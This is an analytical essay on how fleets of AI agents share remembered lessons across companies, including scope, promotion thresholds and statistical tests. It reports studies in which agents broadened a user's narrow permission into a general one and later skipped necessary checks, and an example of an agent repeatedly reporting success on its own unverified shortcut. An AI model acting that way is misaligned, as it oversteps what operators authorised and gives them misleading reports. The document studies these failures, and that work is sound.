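None of this shows that a model can infer scope. ShareMem took its scopes from website metadata on Mind2Web and from the benchmark's task domains on VitaBench, and it put all of MemoryCode in a single coding scope. Even correct metadata changed which experiences agents received but made little difference to the results. In one run with Qwen, 95% of the retrieved experiences came from the task's own website when ShareMem put the closest scope first, against 59% when it ranked everything by similarity. Averaged over three runs, Qwen's rate of correct steps rose only from 46.22% to 47.16%, and Gemma's stayed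 about the same. The model does have to judge which words in a record are personal values, but the benchmark scores don't measure how often it left one in a shared procedure.

### Sorting by subject

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, suggest judging a memory's scope by what it is about. An agent's record of its own work may be specific to the task and transfer poorly. An observation of something many agents use, such as a public data service, should transfer better because it concerns the service rather than the agent that called it. An agent could apply this rule without knowing much about other companies beyond whether they use the same thing.

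Their system, Cairn, is a rating service built on this idea. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and afterwards submits a rating between 0 and 1 with a written reason. Cairn first gives different spellings of the same address one identifier, so that reports about one service accumulate in one place. It then calculates

score = cμ + (1 − c)/2, where c = n/(n + 3)

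Here n is the total weight of the ratings, and μ is their weighted average after adding one imaginary rating of 1 and one of 0. Each rating's weight halves every three days. A service with no ratings scores 0.5 with zero confidence. One rating of 0 makes μ = 1/3 and c = 1/4, which lowers the score only to 0.458. Ten such ratings at once would lower it to 0.18, but after nine days without new ratings it would be back at 0.44. This decay suits a report that a service is down, but it would suit the retry lesson poorly, because that lesson doesn't become less true after two weeks without new ratings.

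Chard and colleagues tested the ratings but not the claim about transfer. In simulations, scores closely tracked the true accuracy of unreliable agents, but the system failed once dishonest raters approached a majority. In a search test on real ratings, the right tool or source appeared in the first five results 65% of the time. This fell to 34% for tools and sources with mostly negative ratings, so agents were least likely to find the warnings.

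*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gives some support to the other half of the claim, that records of an agent's own work transfer poorly. In one case, a coding agent copied exact commands from the record of a different task, and they failed because they were incompatible with the new environment.

A lesson's subject is still an imperfect guide to its scope. The lesson about the midnight fault describes the environment, but only one company uses that server. Even a public service can behave differently for different customers, because they may pay for plans with different request limits.

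### Applying the methods to the four lessons

The table applies each method's instructions to the four lessons from the coding fleet. Its entries are reasoned predictions, not test results.

| Lesson | Label an audience | Separate procedure from preference | Sort by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and retry | Everyone | Share the procedure and leave the waiting time blank | Share, because many agents use the service |
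| Name branches after tickets | One user, if the model recognizes a convention | Share "look up the naming scheme" and keep "ticket number" local | Keep local, because it concerns the company's own work |
| Run tests one at a time | Everyone, which is right only if the entry mentions the shared database | No obvious place, because a shared database is not anyone's preference | Keep local, because the test suite is private, so other companies lose the lesson |
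| Merge without a second reviewer | One user, if the record shows who gave permission | Share "check whether this operator requires a review" and keep the answer local | Share by mistake, if the note says that the platform accepts unreviewed merges |

Separating procedure from preference handles the branch rule best, because every company gets something it can use. It also handles the merge well in principle, but the details of the instructions matter. For service tasks, Hu and colleagues tell the model that maintains the shared pool to remove unnecessary confirmation steps when the task already authorizes the action. That makes sense for a food order, but each operator has to decide whether a merge needs a second look.

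All three methods depend on how the agent describes what happened. Suppose the company's server rejects any branch without a ticket number in its name. The agent's record then contains an error, a new name and a successful upload, and the agent will likely conclude that "branch names must contain a ticket number or the upload fails". This is still a convention, since the company could change the check. But the record looks like a technical failure with a technical fix, which the splitter in MIXUA is supposed to put in the reusable stream.

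A model can just as easily mistake a general lesson for a local one. It may keep "The user wants us to wait a minute before calling the service again" local because the sentence sounds like a personal preference, even though it contains the general lesson about retrying.

### How lessons lose their conditions

Agents also tend to write down more than they learned. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, describe this with two sets. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the original interaction H justifies some behaviour, and sc(m) the situations that the note m covers. The note is too broad if

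sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

that is, if it covers at least one situation that the interaction did not justify.

Suppose an operator lets the agent merge without a second reviewer in the documentation repository, and 5 of its next 100 merges are there. If the agent's note limits the permission to that repository and the agent follows it exactly, only those 5 merges skip the second review. If the note is only "merge without a second reviewer", all 100 skip it, including 95 that the operator never exempted. Checking the note against the original case would not reveal the error, because the note is correct for the documentation repository.

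Liang and colleagues measured how often this happens by having five Claude models do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model first asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it to stop asking, and the model then wrote a note. The researchers compared the scope of each note with that of the instruction on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. Of 599 notes, 93.0% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. The simulated user's wording may explain some of this, since "you don't need to keep asking me" is easy to take as a lasting request.

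The notes changed what agents did later. In simulated tasks with much higher stakes, agents with such a note acted without a necessary check in 66–81% of attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Claude Opus 4.7. Without memory, both did so in less than 1% of attempts. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that the original permission did not cover, so we should not expect these rates in ordinary work. They also gave each model only the notes it had written. In a shared pool, a note like this could reach operators who never gave any permission.

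Giving agents the original transcript instead of a note reduced unsafe actions, but the two models still acted unsafely in 10–60% of attempts. Ratings of how broad the notes were did not consistently predict unsafe actions, so a model that checks only a lesson's text before sharing it would miss some lessons that lead to unsafe behavior.

Rewriting lessons can do further damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it had solved without memory. The model wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and revised those lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. It still solved all of them when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, so the repeated revision caused the decline.

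Zhang and colleagues attribute the deterioration of memory partly to lessons losing the conditions under which they apply, to grouping unlike tasks together, and to drawing lessons from too few kinds of example. They also found that memory deteriorated faster when a single update mixed different kinds of task. A shared pool that keeps revising notes from many companies may run the same risk, although the experiments did not test mixing notes from different companies.

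Abstraction can still help. *Memory Transfer Learning* found that more abstract memories transferred better between coding tasks because they left out file paths and commands that didn't fit the new task. MemCo replaces named objects with their roles for a similar purpose. But a model has to decide which details to remove, which is the original problem of scope. In "Our tests use the database on server 12", other companies don't need the server number, but whether the lesson applies to them depends on whether their tests share a database. A model that removes the whole phrase as local detail keeps only "run the tests one at a time" and loses that condition.

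Sometimes no single general rule can be right, because environments that look the same at some point call for incompatible actions. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that an agent that performs nearly as well as possible in all such environments must remember something that distinguishes them. For example, two new repositories with no branches yet may look identical to an agent, although one company wants ticket numbers in branch names and the other wants initials. A pooled note that names one scheme will be wrong at one of the companies, however carefully it is worded. The agent needs to remember which company it is working for, or at least that it has to ask.

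Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records as evidence instead of replacing them with summaries. An agent, or whoever reviews the lesson later, could then recover a condition missing from the summary. Within one deployment, this mostly requires storage. Sharing the records across companies is harder because the record that explains why the tests interfered may also describe a customer's private systems. In that case, only the summary can be shared.

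## How many deployments must confirm a lesson before all receive it?

An agent may at first misjudge how widely a lesson applies, but experience in other deployments can correct it. If agents there reach the same conclusion, the lesson probably holds more widely, and the fleet can share it with every deployment. Two recent designs use this idea. Mubit, a commercial memory service, counts the agents that have confirmed a lesson, while MemCo, a research system, counts the episodes (attempts at a task) that support it. Neither counts deployments, so a lesson confirmed at only one company can pass either test.

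### Mubit's promotion ladder

Mubit's *Runs, sessions, and scopes*, part of the service's documentation, describes four levels at which agents can see a lesson:

- **Run:** one unit of work, such as a support ticket.
- **Session:** a group of related runs.
- **Global:** every run on one installation.
- **Org:** every installation that belongs to one customer.

A lesson that keeps reappearing in new runs becomes a candidate for the next level. Agents can't write a lesson directly to the org level. According to Mubit's *Shared team memory*, a lesson reaches that level only if it recurs, has outcomes from at least two distinct actors, and is tested in a trial where the runs that receive it do no worse than the runs that don't.

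The last requirement exists because agents act on shared lessons without seeing the evidence for them. In Mubit's example, a support agent records a lesson that it can skip reproducing a fault when the customer is on a certain plan, since those customers are usually right. It follows its own rule and keeps reporting success. The lesson recurs, but every reported success comes from that one agent, so the service holds the lesson back until another agent confirms it.

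The global level is less protected. An agent with permission to write lessons can publish one to every run on the installation without any confirmation. Mubit tells operators to treat this as deliberate publishing and to deny the permission to agents that shouldn't have it.

Two actors may also work for the same company. That is reasonable at the org level, where lessons stay within one customer. If two agents at a company find that branch names need a ticket number, the company's other agents should know. But a fleet serving many companies would need confirmations from distinct companies, because otherwise those two agents could spread their company's convention to all the others.

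Promoting a lesson by mistake can also make it harder to override. Mubit adds 0.15 to the retrieval confidence of org-level lessons and nothing to run-level ones, so a wrongly promoted lesson gains an advantage over the local note that would correct it.

Operators can change the number of actors and the size of the trial. The documentation describes the design but doesn't report how often it promotes a bad lesson or holds back a good one.

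### MemCo's rule

*MemCo* has a more explicit rule and an accompanying experiment. Each agent keeps a detailed local memory and turns parts of it into records that others might use. Suppose an agent has boiled water by filling a kettle at the kitchen sink and putting it on the stove. The shareable record is a general procedure: find water, fill the object, move it to a heating device and heat it. The record keeps the condition that the object can hold water and tolerate heat, but omits the particular kettle, sink and stove.

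The system then collects votes on each record:

1. It treats two agents' records as the same only if their type, conditions, actions and outcome match exactly after this rewriting.
2. It reads signals from the environment, such as progress or an error, to decide whether an episode supports or contradicts a record. No language model makes this judgement.
3. It gives each record at most one vote per episode, however often the action occurred. For an ordinary procedure, a contradiction outweighs any support in the same episode.
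4. It adds up the votes from all agents and calculates a score.

The score is the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true rate of support:

W = (n₊ + z²/2 − z√(n₊n₋/s + z²/4)) / (s + z²)

Here n₊ is the number of supporting episodes, n₋ is the number of contradicting ones, and s is their sum. The constant z sets how cautious the bound is. MemCo uses 1.645, so the bound would exceed the true rate about 5% of the time if the episodes were independent. MemCo promotes a complete and informative record when W reaches 0.35. It recalculates the scores as votes arrive and removes records that no longer pass.

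| Supporting episodes | Contradicting episodes | W | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 43 | 57 | 0.35 | Yes |

A lesson can pass after only two episodes if it worked in both, even if both came from the same agent. If an agent at one company names 20 branches after tickets and has no trouble, the branch rule scores 0.88. The last row is worse, because a lesson that works in all 43 episodes at company A and fails in all 57 at company B would still pass. The agents at B would then receive a lesson that has never worked there.

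A company that never tries a practice contributes no votes against it. If every agent at a second company follows the existing branch names and uses initials, no episode there contradicts the ticket rule, and the rule's score stays at 0.88.

The researchers acknowledge part of the problem. Counting each episode once stops repeated actions within it from inflating the score, but they note that this doesn't make different episodes independent.

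### What the MemCo experiment shows

The main test of the rule used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Four agents each learned from 100 tasks in a different type of room (kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms or bathrooms). The researchers then froze both memories, and every agent attempted the same 77 tasks in familiar room layouts and 70 in new ones, for totals of 308 and 280 runs.

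Sharing memory helped in new layouts, where agents succeeded in 251 of 280 runs with only their own memory, 272 with only the shared memory, and 274 with both. In familiar layouts, agents did about as well with only their own memory (297 of 308 runs) as with only the shared memory (296).

The researchers also compared the Wilson bound with the raw fraction of supporting episodes, using 0.35 as the threshold for both. The Wilson bound cut the shared memory from 736 records to 426, and success rose by 2.27 percentage points (seven runs) in familiar layouts and 1.43 points (four runs) in new ones. The table converts the reported percentages into runs.

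| Promotion rule | Shared records | Successes in familiar layouts (of 308) | Successes in new layouts (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fraction, 0.35 | 736 | 293 | 270 |
| Wilson bound, 0.25 | 735 | 297 | 274 |
| Wilson bound, 0.35 | 426 | 300 | 274 |
| Wilson bound, 0.50 | 294 | 296 | 273 |

Success hardly changes between the three Wilson thresholds. The memories with 736 and 735 records differ by four successful runs in each kind of layout. If they hold nearly the same records, as their sizes suggest, that difference could easily be noise. A smaller memory is still useful because it takes less computation to search, but the experiment doesn't show that stricter promotion made agents more successful.

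How agents used the shared memory made a much larger difference. MemCo normally drops records that conflict with the current situation and gives the agent fewer than two per decision on average. When the researchers kept the same shared memory but added five local and five shared records to every decision, successful runs fell by 33 in familiar layouts and 45 in new ones. Filtering records well when they are used can apparently make up for loose promotion, at least where the agent can see what makes a record unsuitable.

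ALFWorld is also an easy test of scope because conventions don't conflict between rooms. An agent can clean a cloth in a kitchen sink or a bathroom basin, so over-promotion does little harm there. The choice of threshold could matter more at companies with different conventions.

### Why episodes are a poor unit

Episodes from the same deployment tend to come out alike, so they carry less information than the same number from different deployments. Statisticians adjust for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

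n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Here n is the total number of episodes and m is the number from each deployment, assumed to be the same for all of them. ICC is the *intraclass correlation*, the fraction of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between deployments. At an ICC of 0, a second episode in the same deployment is as informative as one from a different deployment. At an ICC of 1, every episode in a deployment has the same outcome, so repeating the action there adds no information. A strict local convention has an ICC close to 1 because it nearly always works in one deployment and nearly always fails in another.

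If the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.8, twenty episodes from one deployment count as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent episodes. Twenty episodes split evenly among ten deployments count as 20 / (1 + 0.8), or about 11. Adding more episodes from a single deployment can never raise its effective number above 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

This correction would fix much of what is wrong with MemCo's rule. For a record with s supporting episodes and no contradictions, the Wilson bound is s / (s + 2.7). If 20 episodes are treated as independent, the bound is 0.88. With the effective size of 1.2, it falls to 0.31 and the record stays local, while with the effective size of 11, it is 0.80.

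One deployment isn't enough to estimate a lesson's ICC, because it shows no variation between deployments. A fleet would have to borrow a value from similar lessons that many deployments have tried. It would be simpler to give each deployment one vote, which amounts to assuming an ICC of 1. This wastes some information about lessons that work inconsistently in every deployment, such as a retry that succeeds four times in five, but it prevents one busy company from outvoting the others. *MemCo* already stores the source of each record's evidence, so the change would be small.

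### How many deployments are enough

Even if each deployment counts only once, two confirmations are weak evidence that a lesson is general. Suppose a lesson holds in 60% of deployments. The chance that two randomly chosen deployments both confirm it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If a fleet has 1,000 such lessons and requires two confirmations, it will share about 360 of them with every deployment, and each will be wrong in 40% of deployments.

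The number depends on what failure rate the test must reject. If a lesson fails in at least 20% of deployments, the chance that 14 randomly chosen deployments all confirm it is at most 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 deployments, the chance is at most 5.5%. Rejecting a failure rate of 20% or more at the conventional 5% significance level therefore takes 14 unanimous confirmations.

| Failure rate to exclude | Unanimous confirmations needed |
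|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 |
| 40% or more | 6 |
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |

Requiring unanimity withholds many good lessons, though. A lesson that holds in 95% of deployments is general by most standards, yet it would pass 14 checks in a row only 49% of the time. A rule that allows one failure in 22 checks keeps the error rate below 5% and promotes the same lesson 70% of the time.

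Fewer confirmations are needed to distinguish a general lesson from a less general one when they hold in very different shares of deployments. Two confirmations are about 23 times as likely for a lesson that holds in 95% of deployments as for one that holds in 20%, but only 2.5 times as likely as for one that holds in 60%. A few independent confirmations are therefore good at catching a purely local convention, but poor at catching a lesson that works in most deployments and fails in the rest.

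The right number also depends on how much harm a wrong lesson does. Suppose that before any deployment tests a lesson, every possible success rate is equally likely. After *k* confirmations and no failures, the probability that the lesson holds in the next deployment is (k + 1) / (k + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. If a wrong lesson does as much harm as a right one does good, sharing does more good than harm on average once this probability exceeds one half, which takes one confirmation. If a wrong lesson does nine times as much harm, the probability has to exceed 90%, which takes nine confirmations, and if it does 99 times as much harm, sharing takes 99 confirmations. The deployment where the lesson began shouldn't count, because the agent wrote the lesson only after seeing it work there.

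All these figures assume that the deployments are a random sample of those where the lesson's situation can arise. But the first companies to try a lesson may resemble the one it came from. If they are all games studios, for example, twenty confirmations don't show that the lesson will work at a bank.

### Testing whether a lesson works in several places

So far, we have assumed that each deployment either clearly confirms a lesson or clearly doesn't, but real results are noisier. A lesson may appear to work at a company because of a few lucky runs, or a large effect at one company may hide the lack of an effect at others. *Partial conjunction tests* (Benjamini and Heller, 2008, *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*) address both problems by testing whether an effect is present in at least *u* of *n* companies.

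The test starts with a separate p-value for each deployment, which is the probability of results at least as favourable as those seen there if the lesson had no benefit. In the simplest version, the fleet sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

p(u of n) = (n − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the *u*th smallest. If the result is below 0.05, the fleet can conclude that the lesson works in at least *u* of the deployments. The multiplier is there because, if the lesson really worked in only *u* − 1 of them, the other *n* − *u* + 1 would each have a chance of producing a small p-value by luck.

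Suppose five companies have tested running the suite in sequence, with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.03 and 0.40.

| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Works in at least 1 of 5 | 5 × 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Works in at least 2 | 4 × 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Works in at least 3 | 3 × 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Works in at least 4 | 2 × 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Works in all 5 | 1 × 0.40 | 0.40 |

At the 5% level, the evidence supports the lesson at three companies. The lesson could still hold at the other two, which may have too few runs to show it.

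Suppose one company has a p-value of one in a billion and the other four have p-values between 0.3 and 0.8. A test that pools everything would show a highly significant benefit. The partial conjunction test for two companies gives 4 × 0.3, which is above 1, so there is no evidence of a benefit beyond the first company. MemCo's total of supporting episodes can't be used to tell a benefit at one company from a benefit at several.

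The test doesn't replace the count of 14, because it describes only the deployments that took part and the count concerns deployments the fleet hasn't tried. The test also needs enough runs in each deployment to produce a small p-value, but an agent may meet a rare situation only once or twice a year. A fleet with thousands of candidate lessons must also correct for running thousands of tests. Benjamini and Heller show how to limit the proportion of false findings when screening many hypotheses.

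### When confirmations are not independent

Fourteen confirmations are worth less if several of them have the same cause. The most obvious shared cause in a fleet is the model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A fleet runs copies of one model, so its agents probably share even more mistakes.

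The formula for effective sample size shows roughly how much correlated errors reduce the evidence that deployments provide. If the errors of any two deployments have a correlation of 0.3, an illustrative figure, ten deployments count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of deployments would count as more than about 3.3.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson that many episodes had produced but that was wrong. The researchers built a memory system that IBM uses in its agent products, and tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated applications such as email and payments. The lesson was to read a long list one page at a time until a page has fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the application's default was 5, so when it received five items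 it concluded that it had reached the last page and missed the rest. One model had run the agent in all these episodes and had written and merged the lessons. The researchers corrected the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page comes back empty. They conclude that recurrence is evidence that a lesson is general, but doesn't show that it is correct.

Checking outcomes reduces this problem more than polling agents does. Ten copies of a model may all approve a bad rule for reading pages, but an external check that counts the items will expose it. MemCo takes its votes from the environment, and Jayaram and colleagues take success or failure from the benchmark's evaluator. A shared model can still misidentify why a task succeeded, because the evaluator reports only that it passed.

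Shared templates also reduce the number of independent confirmations. Ten companies that started from the same two templates provide at most two independent confirmations of any habit that comes from the templates, but they can still provide ten of a lesson about a public payment service. Because the number depends on the lesson, a fleet needs a record of which deployments share templates, default settings or administrators.

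Someone may also create false identities. A rule requiring two distinct actors gives little protection if one person can register both. Raising the requirement to 14 makes the attack slower, but not much harder if accounts are free. Counting paying customers or verified companies instead of accounts makes each extra confirmation more expensive.

Sharing a lesson can also produce confirmations that aren't independent. Suppose the branch rule reaches ten new companies that haven't yet chosen a naming scheme. Each agent follows the rule, the work succeeds, as it would have with initials, and the agent records the rule again as a lesson from experience. The pool now has ten more confirmations, but all of them come from the first company's choice.

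Mubit's design may be open to this problem. According to Mubit's *The learning loop*, the service adds relevant lessons to later requests, including in other runs, and when an agent learns a near-duplicate of an existing lesson, the service treats it as a recurrence of the original. If it counts duplicates from agents that had already received the lesson, sharing will make the lesson look better supported. The control arm limits this effect because its agents work without the lesson. MemCo's experiment avoided the problem by freezing the memory during testing, but agents in a live system would use shared records and cast new votes on them.

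A fleet can guard against this by recording, with every episode, whether the agent had seen the lesson. Agreement from an agent that hadn't seen it counts as an independent discovery. If the agent had seen it, what its success shows depends on the lesson. A service accepting a request after the agent waits and retries as advised shows that the advice can work there, but if an agent names a branch as advised and nobody objects, that shows only that the company tolerates the name. The fleet should always count failures by agents that followed a lesson, because they are useful in both cases.

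Once every agent has a lesson, no agent can discover it independently. Collecting more independent discoveries therefore requires withholding the lesson from some deployments for a while, and if the lesson is good, those deployments miss out on its benefits in the meantime.

### Lessons that occur only once

The main objection to waiting for confirmation is that many useful lessons may never get it. In Jayaram and colleagues' tests of IBM's system, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons from 147 training episodes. The system merged equivalent lessons into 191 guidelines and recorded how many lessons supported each. Most of them, 144, had only one.

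On 168 test tasks, the agent completed 134 without memory and 150 with all 191 guidelines. With only the 47 guidelines that had at least two supporting lessons, it completed 144. Requiring a second supporting lesson would therefore have lost six of the 16 tasks gained with the full set. With an earlier version, in which the model condensed everything into 12 rules, the agent completed 139.

A difference of six tasks is close to the noise, since the researchers disregard differences of fewer than about five. A second experiment gives somewhat stronger support. With a different agent and GLM-5.3-Flash, the average success rate over two runs was 87.8% without memory, 88.4% with the 29 guidelines that had at least three supporting lessons, and 93.2% with all 164. Guidelines with only one or two supporting lessons accounted for nearly all of the gain.

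Weaker models may not benefit in the same way. The model gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 53.6% with a core of 24 well-supported guidelines, and 51.2% with all 199. It did best, averaging 55.4%, with about 29 guidelines selected for each task. The researchers conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model.

These results are a good reason to remember one-off lessons, but they don't show that a fleet should share them widely. The comparison between one-off and recurring lessons comes from a single benchmark, AppWorld, where the agents learned and were tested in the same simulated applications. A lesson about how one application behaves therefore remained true during the test. This is like a fleet keeping a lesson in the deployment where an agent learned it. The support counts also cover only repeated lessons within AppWorld, so they don't measure agreement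 between companies.

The objection is stronger for rare situations that many companies share. In one case from IBM's products, an assistant submitted an expense claim with a receipt in an image format that the system didn't accept, then converted the file and submitted the claim again. It learned to convert receipts first, and later needed only one submission for another employee's receipt in a different unsupported format. The researchers present this as an illustration rather than a controlled test. If a fleet required 14 confirmations, the lesson would stay at one company until agents at 14 others had learned it independently. If the situation arises at one company in 20, the fleet would need about 280 companies to collect 14 confirmations.

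The company where such a lesson arose can use it at once, and even before full promotion, agents elsewhere can receive it as an unconfirmed suggestion when they face a closely matching task. One independent confirmation, or even none, could be enough to offer the suggestion, because converting a receipt unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, while submitting a claim twice may cause a duplicate payment.

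## How do mixed-effects models separate shared effects from local ones?

Counting confirmations reduces each deployment's experience to a yes or a no. If a lesson raises the success rate by 30 percentage points at one company and by 2 at another, each result counts as one confirmation. A *mixed-effects model* uses the size of the effect instead. It estimates how much a lesson helps on average, how much that effect differs between deployments, and how the lesson would probably affect the success rate in a deployment that hasn't used it.

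### The model

Suppose a fleet tests a lesson by giving it to agents for some tasks and withholding it for others. The model describes the outcome of task *i* in deployment *j* as

yᵢⱼ = aⱼ + (β + bⱼ)xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and x is 1 if the agent had the lesson and 0 if it didn't. The baseline a is the deployment's success rate without the lesson. The lesson's effect has a shared part, β, and a local deviation, b. The last term, e, stands for everything else that affects whether a task succeeds. If β is 8 percentage points and b is −6 in one deployment, the lesson raises success there by 2 points, perhaps from 70% to 72%.

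The local deviations are assumed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of τ². Statisticians call β a fixed effect and the deviations random effects, which is why the model is called "mixed". τ² measures the lesson's *heterogeneity*. If τ² is zero, the lesson has the same effect everywhere, but if it is large, an operator can infer little from β about the effect in any one deployment.

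Each deployment needs its own baseline because some have easier work than others. Suppose a lesson has no effect. At one company, where 90% of tasks succeed, the agent uses it in 80 tasks out of 100. At another, where 50% succeed, the agent uses it in 20 out of 100. When the two companies' records are pooled, tasks with the lesson succeed 82% of the time and tasks without it 58%. The apparent benefit of 24 points arises entirely because the agent uses the lesson more at the company with easier tasks.

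A company where 97% of tasks already succeed cannot gain 8 percentage points, so statisticians often apply the same model to the odds of success. The examples here use percentage points because they are easier to follow.

### Partial pooling

A fleet could estimate a lesson's effect at each company from that company's runs alone, but a few lucky runs would distort the estimate. It could instead use the fleet's average for every company, but this would hide real differences. Meager (2015), in *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, points out that both choices make a strong assumption. Using separate estimates assumes that all the variation between places reflects real differences, while using a single average assumes that all of it is chance. A fleet would keep too many lessons local under the first assumption and share too many under the second.

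*Partial pooling* lies between the two. The estimate for a deployment is a weighted average:

estimate = λ × fleet average + (1 − λ) × the deployment's own result

λ = s² / (s² + τ²)

Here s is the standard error of the deployment's own result, which shrinks as the deployment collects more runs. Suppose the fleet's average effect is 8 points, τ is 4, and a company measures an effect of 20.

| Standard error at the company | Weight on the fleet average | Estimate for the company |
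|---|---|---|
| 12 points (few runs) | 90% | 9.2 |
| 4 points | 50% | 14 |
| 1 point (many runs) | 6% | 19.3 |

A new customer's agent therefore relies mostly on the fleet's experience at first and gradually shifts to the company's own, so nobody has to choose a date when local evidence starts to count. The value of τ matters as much as the number of runs, since a small τ pulls each company's result towards the average and a large τ leaves it almost unchanged.

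### Two lessons with the same average

Suppose six deployments each test two lessons, using about 200 runs with each lesson and 200 without it. If around 80% of runs succeed, the standard error of each estimated effect is about 4 percentage points. Both lessons raise the success rate by an average of 8.5 points across the deployments, but Lesson A's effects are 9, 7, 11, 8, 6 and 10 points, while Lesson B's are 30, 2, −3, 28, −4 and −2.

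The fleet estimates τ² by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of the results. A standard error of 4 points means a chance variance of 16. Lesson A's six results have a variance of 3.5, which is less than chance would usually produce, so the estimate of τ² is zero. Lesson B's results have a variance of 256.7, so the estimate of τ² is 240.7, which makes τ about 15.5 points.

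The next step is to predict the effect in a seventh deployment. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, propose a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the true effect in a new place 95% of the time:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average. The formula adds τ² because the new deployment will have its own deviation, no matter how precisely we estimate the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of deployments minus two. Six deployments give four degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.78, which is larger than the usual 1.96 because τ² is uncertain.

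For lesson A, the standard error is 4/√6, or 1.63, so the interval is 8.5 ± 4.5. For lesson B, the standard error is √(256.7/6), or 6.54, and the interval is 8.5 ± 2.78 × √(240.7 + 42.8), or 8.5 ± 46.7.

| | Lesson A | Lesson B |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Estimated τ | 0 | 15.5 |
| 95% prediction interval | 4 to 13 | −38 to 55 |
| Chance of a benefit in a new deployment | 99.7% | 68% |

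A model that assumed one common effect would give both lessons an average of 8.5, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 11.7, so the fleet would promote both. Higgins and colleagues show the same problem with eight real medical trials that agree closely and 80 invented ones that vary widely. The two sets have the same average, and they also have the same standard error because the larger number of invented trials offsets the disagreement among them.

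Partial pooling also affects the two lessons differently. For lesson B, λ is 16/256.7, or 6%, so the estimate for the first deployment moves only from 30 to 28.7. That company should keep the lesson whether or not it is adopted across the fleet. For lesson A, λ is 1, so all six estimates become 8.5, including the one for the company that measured 6.

Whether promotion should be based on the prediction as well as the average depends partly on how much weight losses get relative to gains. If a point lost at one company matters as much as a point gained at another, and the fleet must share a lesson with everyone or no one, the average is enough and the two lessons are equally good. But operators bear their own losses, so losses may deserve more weight. Under lesson B, three companies gain a total of 60 points and the other three lose a total of 9. If losses count nine times as much as gains,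 the lesson's average value falls from 8.5 to (60 − 81)/6, or −3.5, while lesson A's stays at 8.5.

One possible rule is to promote a lesson if it has at least a 90% chance of helping in a new deployment. Lesson A would pass and lesson B would not. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) similarly recommends that medical researchers report the share of comparable settings in which they expect a worthwhile benefit or harm.

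### Users, teams and companies

Deployments sit inside one another. A user belongs to a team, the team to a company and the company to an industry, and the model can give each level its own deviation:

effect = β + industry + company + team + user

Each level also has its own variance. Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, are 4 for industries, 36 for companies, 9 for teams and 1 for users. Suppose also that the fleet has measured the effect precisely wherever it has already worked. The uncertainty about the effect for a new user then depends on whether the fleet has already worked in that user's industry, company and team.

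| Where the new user works | Remaining variance | 95% range around the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A team the fleet knows | 1 | ± 2 points |
| A new team in a known company | 1 + 9 = 10 | ± 6 points |
| A new company in a known industry | 10 + 36 = 46 | ± 13 points |
| A new industry | 46 + 4 = 50 | ± 14 points |

If the best estimate is 8 points in every row, the lesson almost certainly helps another team in the same company, where the range is 2 to 14. It could easily do harm at another company, where the range is −5 to 21, and knowing the industry barely narrows that range. The fleet should therefore share the lesson throughout a company but not beyond it, which is more useful guidance than labeling the lesson "local" or "general". The branch rule would show the same pattern more extremely, with nearly all its variance at the company level.

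Leaving a level out of the model makes the results look more certain than they are. Meager warns that if a household's village or district matters and the model ignores it, the model underestimates how alike households in the same place are and produces ranges that are too narrow. A fleet's model would have the same problem if it treated twenty teams at one company as twenty unrelated deployments. Estimating a level's variance also requires several units at that level, so a model fitted to customers in only two industries can predict very little about a third.

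### What these models found in aid programmes

Development economists have used mixed-effects models for years to study whether a programme that worked in one country will work in another. They have better data than most agent fleets do, because researchers tested many of the programmes in randomized trials.

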